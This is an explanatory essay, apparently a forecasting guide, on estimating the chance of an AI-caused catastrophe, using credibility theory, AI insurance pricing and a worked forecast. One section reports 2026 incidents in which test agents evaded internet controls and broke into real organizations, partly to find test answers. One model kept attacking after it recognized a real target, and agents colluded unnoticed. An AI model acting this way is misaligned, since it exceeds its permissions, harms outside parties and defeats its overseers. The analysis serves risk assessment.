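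Overlapping data do matter for Phoenix, because it supplied 40 percent of the miles behind the overall rate. Its own record gets 45.5 percent of the weight directly and another 21.9 percent through the overall rate, or about 67 percent in total. If the complement included only the other three cities, it would be 7.41, and the estimate for Phoenix would rise from 4.4 to 5.4. Giving Phoenix's record some extra weight is reasonable, because an average of three cities is uncertain too, but a forecaster should choose that weight deliberately.

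Jang also built a larger model with separate effects for cities, software versions and combinations of the two. It measures how similar cities are in their roads, population and history of human crashes, so that the estimate for a new city relies most on data from similar cities. Jang tested several models by predicting each city from the other three. Models that let cities differ did far better than one that gave every city the same rate, but the similarity measure brought no clear improvement. Simulations suggested that it would take about twelve cities to reliably detect its advantage over a simpler measure. If it takes a dozen cities to learn which kind of similarity matters for car crashes, forecasters can't expect to learn this for AI catastrophes from a handful of reference classes in which none has occurred.

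The model's median forecasts for cities with no data were 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, all far below the lowest rate in the four existing cities. They are probably this low because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. One version accounts for about 99 percent of the crashes, and in the model its estimated effect is to multiply the crash rate by about six. Multiplying the three forecasts by six brings them back into the range of the existing cities.

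### Pricing AI agents without a record of losses

Waymo's cars do one job and have driven many millions of miles. Insurers know much less about AI agents that write code, handle customers or make payments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, and that older policies that don't mention AI may cover some of the rest.

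*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a basic formula for pricing this risk:

expected loss = severity × probability × usage

Severity can often be estimated from similar losses that didn't involve AI, since a data breach costs about the same whether a person or an AI agent caused it. Probability is harder to estimate. One proposal is to test each agent in simulations of its normal work, count the failures, and use the results in place of claims data. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, would help estimate how bad the worst losses could be. These tests apply to the current system, while claims data describe earlier versions of a technology that changes within months.

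*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) also treats severity and probability separately. Because AI agents have no systematic claims history, it uses loss records from outside AI to estimate how large losses could be, but not how often AI will cause them. Forecasters can do the same with a reference class that resembles AI in only one respect. For example, past pandemics may be a good guide to how many people an engineered virus could kill, but a poor guide to how often AI will help someone make one.

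Test results look like a large sample, but credibility theory gives a reason for caution. Suppose the failure rate in simulations differs from the rate in real use by an unknown amount with variance b. Running more simulations shrinks v/n but leaves b unchanged, so the weight becomes

Z = a / (a + b + v/n)

which can never exceed a/(a + b). If the gap between simulation and reality varies as much as the agents' true failure rates do, even a million simulated tasks deserve no more than half the weight.

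Nobody has publicly shown how large that gap is. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says its author has seen no public demonstration of the full chain from test score to loss frequency to price. It adds that test results aren't independent data when the insurer also runs the tests, and names the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company as an example. That company employs the corresponding author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so readers should allow for its interest in the approach.

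The proposal could also count safeguards twice. It recommends pricing from test results and giving discounts for better safeguards. Suppose a safeguard cuts an agent's failure rate in tests from 2 to 1 percent. An insurer that bases its price on the 1 percent rate and then gives a 25 percent discount for the safeguard is charging as if the failure rate were 0.75 percent. The discount makes sense only if the tests ran without the safeguard, or if the safeguard prevents failures that the tests couldn't detect.

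*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that even crude estimates of future catastrophic costs could help, because AI companies have incentives to play those costs down. This supports making companies face some cost, which even an inaccurate price can do. Better data would help with ordinary losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal incident database to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how severe they are.

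### When the case has no observations

For superhuman AI, n is zero, so Z is zero and the estimate is the class mean, whatever k is. The forecast therefore depends entirely on the choice of class, and Bühlmann's formula doesn't help choose the class.

Forecasters also have trouble estimating k. Insurers calculate it from the records of many customers. If no member of a class has ever had a catastrophe, the observed variation within and between members is zero, and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Jang had a milder version of this problem with four cities. A standard default assumption about how much cities differ produced predictions for new cities that spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a narrower one. Forecasters of catastrophes have to make a similar judgment with less data.

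The case-specific estimate for an AI catastrophe usually comes from an argument rather than observed trials, so it has no n. A reader of a detailed argument for a 20 percent risk could ask how many trials it should count as. With a class mean of 1 percent and k at 50, the combined estimate is 4.2 percent if the argument counts as ten trials and 10.5 percent if it counts as 50. Credibility theory gives no way to choose between them. It also assumes that a case's own record is unbiased, so that good and bad luck balance out over many cases, whereas a flawed argument can be wrong in the same direction every time someone repeats it.

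Actuaries sometimes set weights by judgment. The actuarial standard lets them give a record full, partial or no credibility without a rigorous mathematical model. But actuaries can use next year's claims to check whether the weight was reasonable, and a forecaster of human extinction has no similar way to check.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a case in which sparse data and judgment worked well. In the 1970s, when there had been few reactor accidents, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious one would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. An equal average of the two probabilities would have given about 1 in 780, within a factor of two of the insurers' estimate. The geometric mean would have given about 1 in 2,800. This is a single success, selected to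 show what insurers can do, so it is weak evidence for trusting insurers or ordinary averages in general.

### When to average and when to update

Averaging and Bayesian updating need different inputs. To average, a forecaster needs two answers to the same question, such as two estimates of a system's incident rate. To update, the forecaster needs one answer and a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio, such as a failed safety test. The forecaster can't average the test result with the base rate because the result isn't itself a probability.

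Confusion arises when the same evidence is available in both forms. Suppose the base rate for an incident is 1 percent, and a system fails a safety test with a likelihood ratio of 5. An engineer who knows the system but not the base rate estimates 10 percent, mainly because of the failed test. The forecaster could use the test result or the engineer's estimate, but here are four things the forecaster might do:

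| Method | Forecast | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Update the base rate on the failed test | 4.8% | The base rate and the test each enter once |
| Average, with a weight of one quarter on the engineer's estimate | 3.3% | The test enters once, through the engineer |
| Average in the same way, then update on the failed test | 14% | The test enters twice |
| Update on the failed test, then average equally with the base rate | 2.9% | The base rate enters twice |

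The 14 percent is higher than the engineer's own estimate, even though the forecaster gave that estimate only a quarter of the weight and learned nothing else. This is a useful warning sign, but the same mistake won't always produce it. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the result would be 6.3 percent, which looks like a sensible compromise between 1 and 10 percent.

The 4.8 percent estimate already started from the 1 percent base rate, so averaging the two pulls the forecast too far down, even if doing so seems to respect the outside view. Averaging would be reasonable only if the forecaster thought there was an even chance that the test result meant nothing. In that case, it is clearer to use a smaller likelihood ratio from the start.

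Of the first two methods, updating is better if the forecaster has a good estimate of how often dangerous and safe systems fail the test. Averaging is better if the engineer has relevant knowledge that is hard to break into separate pieces of evidence, and formed the estimate without using the base rate. If the engineer had started from the 1 percent base rate, the 10 percent estimate would already be a posterior, and averaging the two would count the base rate twice.

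The forecaster therefore has to ask the engineer what evidence went into the estimate. If that evidence includes the failed test and a worrying interview with the developer's staff, the forecaster can either average in the estimate and leave both items out of the update, or discard the estimate and give each item its own likelihood ratio.

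## A complete forecast, from the question to the final number

Will an AI agent, acting outside its authorized environment and without direction from a human attacker, cause at least $1 billion in damage before the end of 2028? A forecast made on December 5, 2026 covers 2.07 years. Most of the numbers it needs don't exist, so the forecaster has to assume them and say so.

### Settling the question

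In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the company's own investigation described fake job interviews, malicious downloads and "compromised internal AI tooling". If the question were only whether AI would play a part in $1 billion of damage, the answer would already be yes.

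The theft doesn't count here because people planned and directed it. The FBI blamed a North Korean group and North Korea denied involvement, but neither suggested that an AI agent had acted by itself. Other cases will be less clear, so the forecaster needs written rules:

- A human attacker directs an agent if someone gives it the goal of doing harm or hijacks it. An agent that goes after a real target while doing a legitimate task counts.
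- The agent must enter systems or take actions that its operator did not allow. An agent that wipes a company's records using permissions the company gave it doesn't count.
- Damage means direct losses and repair costs from one connected series of events, minus anything recovered within 90 days. Falls in share prices don't count.
- The damage must happen by December 31, 2028, and an official investigation or audited accounts must put it at $1 billion or more by the end of June 2029.

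The first rule matters for security tests, in which developers tell an agent to break into a simulated company. If the agent breaks into a real one instead, the developers told it to attack, but nobody wanted that company harmed. Without the rule, two forecasters could disagree about whether most of the known cases from 2026 belong in the reference class.

The damage rule has to specify how to count frozen and replenished funds, as the Binance theft shows. Other companies helped freeze about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion stolen, which leaves a net loss of about $3.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that 98 percent of the affected token assets had been replenished by October 31. If Binance paid for that itself, it moved the loss from its customers to its own accounts without reducing it. The loss is far above the threshold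 unless the rule subtracts the replenished assets. But for a $1.5 billion theft with the same share frozen, subtracting only the frozen funds would leave a loss of $825 million.

It is just as important that the question count only damage from one connected series of incidents. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If agents caused 5 percent of such losses through thousands of small incidents, a question about total damage would resolve as yes even if no disaster had occurred.

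### Agent escapes

The closest reference class is the set of AI agents that have reached outside organizations without permission. Several came to light in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that the company called a "warning shot". In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to look for answers to test problems they couldn't solve.

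That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which its Claude models broke into real organizations. The test environment had internet access by mistake, so the models hadn't forced their way out, and the prompt told Claude that it had no access. One model kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

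A few days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a third kind of failure. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI revealed two more escapes the same day.

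Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. AISI's incident brings the total to six. The count depends on the unit, because Anthropic's and AISI's disclosures alone involved 16 runs. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a September monitor entry about incidents between April and July, so a forecaster who counts entries by date could count Anthropic's incidents twice.

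None of the six came close to causing $1 billion in damage, so to get a rate, the forecaster has to estimate the chance that an escape would. Suppose a typical recorded escape costs $1 million to investigate and repair, and escapes become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in cost. Then one in 1,000 would reach $1 billion. Both the typical cost and the tenfold decline are assumptions, and the resulting estimate has as little support as any other number in the forecast.

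The count of six also needs a correction for unreported cases (see "Checking how the cases in the record were selected"). Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but the company didn't find them until July, and the first two affected organizations it reached hadn't noticed anything. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) says OpenAI's staff missed their agents' collusion for weeks. Developers that haven't searched their records may have similar cases. Suppose only a third of escapes become public, so there were really 18.

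Tripling the rate would overstate it, because the 12 missing cases were probably milder than the recorded ones. If each was a quarter as likely as a recorded escape to turn into a disaster, the 12 count as three, and the corrected total is nine. The rate is then 9 × 1/1,000, or 0.009 disasters a year.

These escapes all happened in tests, often with safeguards turned off. Agents in commercial use usually have more safeguards, but some also have access to money and live systems, so it isn't obvious whether escapes are more or less likely there than in tests.

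### Two broader classes

Billion-dollar hacks by people form a second class. AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026) gives the previous record as $1.4 billion, stolen from the exchange Bybit. Investigators have tracked North Korean thefts from cryptocurrency companies since 2017. Counting from that year gives two cases in ten years, or 0.2 a year. This rate is probably low because it leaves out billion-dollar attacks on other kinds of target.

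The forecaster then needs the share of such events that an undirected agent would cause. There were no public cases before 2026, so 1 in 100 is an assumption about what a reasonable person would have said then. A forecaster could instead compare the six escapes with the number of human attacks (Binance alone stopped 57 North Korean attempts during 2026), but couldn't then use the escapes again as evidence, because they would already be part of the base rate.

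The third class is software accidents, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. These accidents involve no attacker, so they resemble the event being forecast more closely than the hacks do. Assume that an accident costing $1 billion happens once every ten years, and that 3 percent of these accidents would come from an AI agent acting outside its authorized environment. The share is low because most accidents happen inside systems that the software had permission to change.

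A base rate drawn from all recorded AI incidents would be falsely reassuring. The OECD's monitor has more than 14,000 entries, according to Globaia, which publishes a selection of them. None meets the definition, which gives a rate of zero in 14,000, but that total includes incidents such as deepfakes and bad chatbot answers, in which no agent could have escaped.

A yearly rate r becomes a probability for the whole period through

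P = 1 − e^(−2.07r)

This calculation treats each rate as known. The rates also describe the world up to 2026, and companies may soon put far more agents in charge of payments, cloud systems or industrial equipment. The forecaster can allow for that by mixing old and new rates, as in "Deciding whether the past rate still applies to AI". If there is a 10 percent chance that wider use makes each rate ten times as high, the forecast for agent escapes becomes 0.9 × 1.8 percent plus 0.1 × 17 percent, or 3.4 percent.

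| Reference class | Yearly rate | Chance by end of 2028 | With a 10% chance of a tenfold rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escapes | 0.009 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 50% |
| Billion-dollar hacks | 0.002 | 0.41% | 0.78% | 25% |
| Software accidents | 0.003 | 0.62% | 1.2% | 25% |
| Weighted average | n/a | 1.2% | 2.2% | 100% |

The 10 percent covers only wider use of agents. Growing hacking ability goes in the evidence list, so raising the 10 percent for it too would count it twice. The first row already reflects the rise in escapes, because its count uses 2026 alone instead of averaging it with years that had fewer.

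The weights are a judgment because, as "Weighting the base rate against case-specific estimates" explains, credibility theory can't set them when the outcome has no observations of its own. Agent escapes get half the weight because they are the only class in which agents did everything the question describes except cause the damage.

### The evidence list

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network on every completed run, without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not how they behave in public use.

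*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) covers the same test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the security company's own tests, in which success on hard problems rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra. These data are new, but they concern one of the same models, so a forecaster who knows AISI's result learns little more from them.

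The expert warnings concern much larger harms. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated that if organizations add no new protections, 18 of 24 AI risks each have more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Harford (2026) criticizes such numbers in *The problem with P(doom)* and quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent.

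Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments and spending more on monitoring. In October, US agencies published voluntary guidance on containing models during tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance so far. Security experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established controls can manage the threat.

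In the table, "ratio alone" is the likelihood ratio that a forecaster who had read nothing else might give an item. "Ratio used" allows for overlap. All the ratios are assumptions.

| Item | Original source | Already in a base rate? | Overlaps with | Ratio alone | Ratio used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, agent escapes | Other escapes | 3 | 4 for all three escape items, in the other two classes only |
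| Claude models enter three organizations | Anthropic's review | Yes, agent escapes | Other escapes; OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review | 2 | Included in the 4 |
| Agents act against real people in a UK test | AISI's investigation | Yes, agent escapes | Other escapes | 2 | Included in the 4 |
| Astra models solve Zero Energy | AISI's test | No | Press report, Irregular's tests | 2 | 2 |
| Press report on Zero Energy | AISI's test | No | Repeats AISI's result | 1.5 | 1 |
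| GPT-6 Astra does well in other tests | Irregular's tests | No | Same model as AISI's test | 1.5 | 1 |
| Binance theft | Binance's investigation | Yes, billion-dollar hacks | None | 1.5 | 1 |
| MIT survey of experts | Experts' judgments | Partly | Hubinger's warning, public forecast | 1.5 | 1.2 for both warnings |
| Hubinger's warning | Hubinger's judgment | Partly | MIT survey, Anthropic's incidents | 1.5 | Included in the 1.2 |
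| Public forecast of AI harm | Panel's judgments | Partly | Expert warnings | 1.5 | 1 |
| New containment measures | OpenAI and Anthropic | No | US guidance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| US guidance on testing | US agencies | No | Companies' measures | 0.8 | 1 |
| Experts who call the threat manageable | Experts' judgments | No | Both items above | 0.8 | 1 |

The ratio of 3 for the Hugging Face incident compares two probabilities, both judged from the start of 2026. An escape like this in 2026 seems fairly likely, say 60 percent, if a billion-dollar disaster is coming by 2028, and might have had a 20 percent chance otherwise. The other two disclosures add less because they came from similar tests and because people had started looking. Lowenstein, a law firm, wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", but they do show that the problem wasn't confined to one company.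 The three together therefore get a ratio of 4, rather than the 12 that multiplying their separate ratios would give.

The assumed probability of the Zero Energy result is 80 percent if a disaster is coming and 40 percent if it isn't, because strong hacking ability is nearly required for this kind of damage but doesn't make an agent misuse it. The base rate for escapes doesn't already include this result. OpenAI compares the main model in the Hugging Face incident to GPT-5.6 Sol in scale, and Claude had used basic techniques.

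The two warnings get a likelihood ratio of 1.2 because people inside AI companies may know about incidents that the public doesn't. The new containment measures get a ratio of 0.6, assuming a 45 percent chance of seeing them if a disaster is coming and a 75 percent chance if not. The government guidance is voluntary and recommends similar protection, so it gets no separate adjustment.

OpenAI's account of its preparations for Astra reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring because the refusals make it harder for people to use the model in attacks. But this question excludes attacks that people direct, so the figure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is left off the list.

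### What to do with public forecasts

No public forecast matches this question. The closest comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031.

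Multiplying these gives about 16 percent by 2031 for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. Spread evenly, that is 6 to 8 percent for the forecast's 25 months. The panel's event has a much higher damage threshold, but 50 deaths would also qualify, and it includes military systems, transport accidents and deliberate misuse.

Other forecasts differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which AI models gave a 0.47 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, gives a 59 percent chance of systemic damage from misaligned AI by 2046. It attributes the high figure to a very broad definition that includes deliberate misuse.

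The panel answered in May and June, before the escapes became public, so its forecast doesn't reflect them. But the forecast probably overlaps with the base rates, because the panel's members knew about earlier hacks and software failures. The forecaster therefore gives the panel's forecast a likelihood ratio of 1 and uses it as a rough check on the final number.

### Two calculations

A forecaster who multiplies every ratio starts from the weighted average of 2.2 percent. A forecaster who uses each item of evidence only once instead updates each class separately and then averages the results, as "Keeping the same evidence out of both the prior and the update" recommends.

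| Step | Multiply everything | Use each item once |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 2.2% | 3.4%, 0.78% and 1.2% by class |
| Three escape items | × 12 | × 1 for agent escapes, × 4 for the others |
| Three reports on hacking ability | × 4.5 | × 2 |
| Binance theft | × 1.5 | × 1 |
| Two expert warnings | × 2.25 | × 1.2 |
| Public forecast | × 1.5 | × 1 |
| Three reassuring items | × 0.38 | × 0.6 |
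| All evidence (odds) | × 105 | × 1.44 for agent escapes, × 5.76 for the others |
| Final forecast | 70% | 5.0% |

No ratio in the list is above 3, and each is easy to defend on its own, but multiplied together they turn a remote possibility into the expected outcome. Multiplying also overcounts the reassuring evidence, but there is less of that evidence.

The separate classes give final forecasts of 4.8 percent for agent escapes, 4.3 percent for hacks and 6.3 percent for accidents. Overlapping sources account for most of the gap between the two calculations. A forecaster who grouped the evidence correctly but still updated the agent-escape class on the escapes would get 11 percent, so using those cases in both the base rate and the update slightly more than doubles the forecast.

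### How far the assumptions move the number

Each row below changes only one assumption. The weaker ratios are 2 for the escapes, 1.2 for hacking ability, 1 for the warnings and 0.4 for the containment measures. The stronger ratios, in the same order, are 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.8.

| Assumption | Central value | Alternatives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | 50%, 25%, 25% | All on hacks, or all on accidents | 4.3% to 6.3% |
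| Likelihood ratios | As in the list | Weaker, or stronger | 1.3% to 14% |
| Chance of a tenfold rate | 10% | None, or 30% | 2.8% to 9.4% |
| Share of escapes reaching $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000, or 1 in 300 | 3.5% to 9.6% |
| Reporting correction | 9 escapes | 6, or 18 | 4.3% to 7.1% |

The class weights hardly affect the final forecast, although the classes' starting rates differed by more than a factor of four. Updating the hack and accident classes on the escapes brought their estimates close to that of the class that already included the escapes. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because one person assumed both the rates and the ratios and could have unintentionally chosen values that made the estimates agree.

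The forecast depends most on the likelihood ratios. With the weaker ratios and no chance of a tenfold rate, it falls to 0.7 percent. With the stronger ratios and a 30 percent chance of a tenfold rate, it rises to 24 percent. Putting all the weight on a single class widens the range to 0.4 to 33 percent.

It is reasonable to report the result as "about 5 percent, with 1 to 15 percent plausible". The range shows how the answer changes with the assumptions and is not a confidence interval. Multiplying everything gives 70 percent, which is well outside even the extremes. The panel's 6 to 8 percent is close to the central forecast, but it is for such a different event that the match could easily be a coincidence.

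### Checking someone else's forecast

A reviewer can start testing a forecast like this by removing one item of evidence and recalculating. Removing the press report lowers the 70 percent forecast to 61 percent. The report describes the same test as AISI's own account, so the drop shows that the test was counted twice. Removing the report doesn't change the 5 percent forecast.

Removing one item can also change how another counts. Without AISI's test, Irregular's results would no longer be redundant. They would enter with their own likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the forecast would fall from 5 percent to 3.8 percent. Without either test, it would fall to 2.6 percent. If the reviewer removes one of the escapes, the count used for the base rate has to change too.

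The reviewer can then ask what would have lowered the forecast. Under the assumptions above, the Astra models had a 20 percent chance of failing Zero Energy if a disaster is coming and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. A failure would therefore have had a ratio of one third, and the final forecast would have been 0.9 percent. If the forecaster says that a failure would have made no difference, because the next model would surely succeed, the success shouldn't have raised the forecast either. The reviewer can also ask whether 141,006 clean runs in Anthropic's review would have lowered the forecast, or whether the forecaster would have dismissed them as a poor search.

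A stricter check uses two people. The first chooses the classes, calculates the rates and lists every fact used for either. The second then reads the evidence and sets the likelihood ratios. The second person needs to know that the agent-escape class already includes six cases from 2026, so that they give those cases a ratio of 1 for that class. They shouldn't see the 2.2 percent, because it could tempt them to choose ratios that produce an answer they like.

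This separation is imperfect in late 2026, because almost anyone qualified to set the prior has heard about Hugging Face. It helps to list in writing which data the prior may use, and to ask several people to set it independently.
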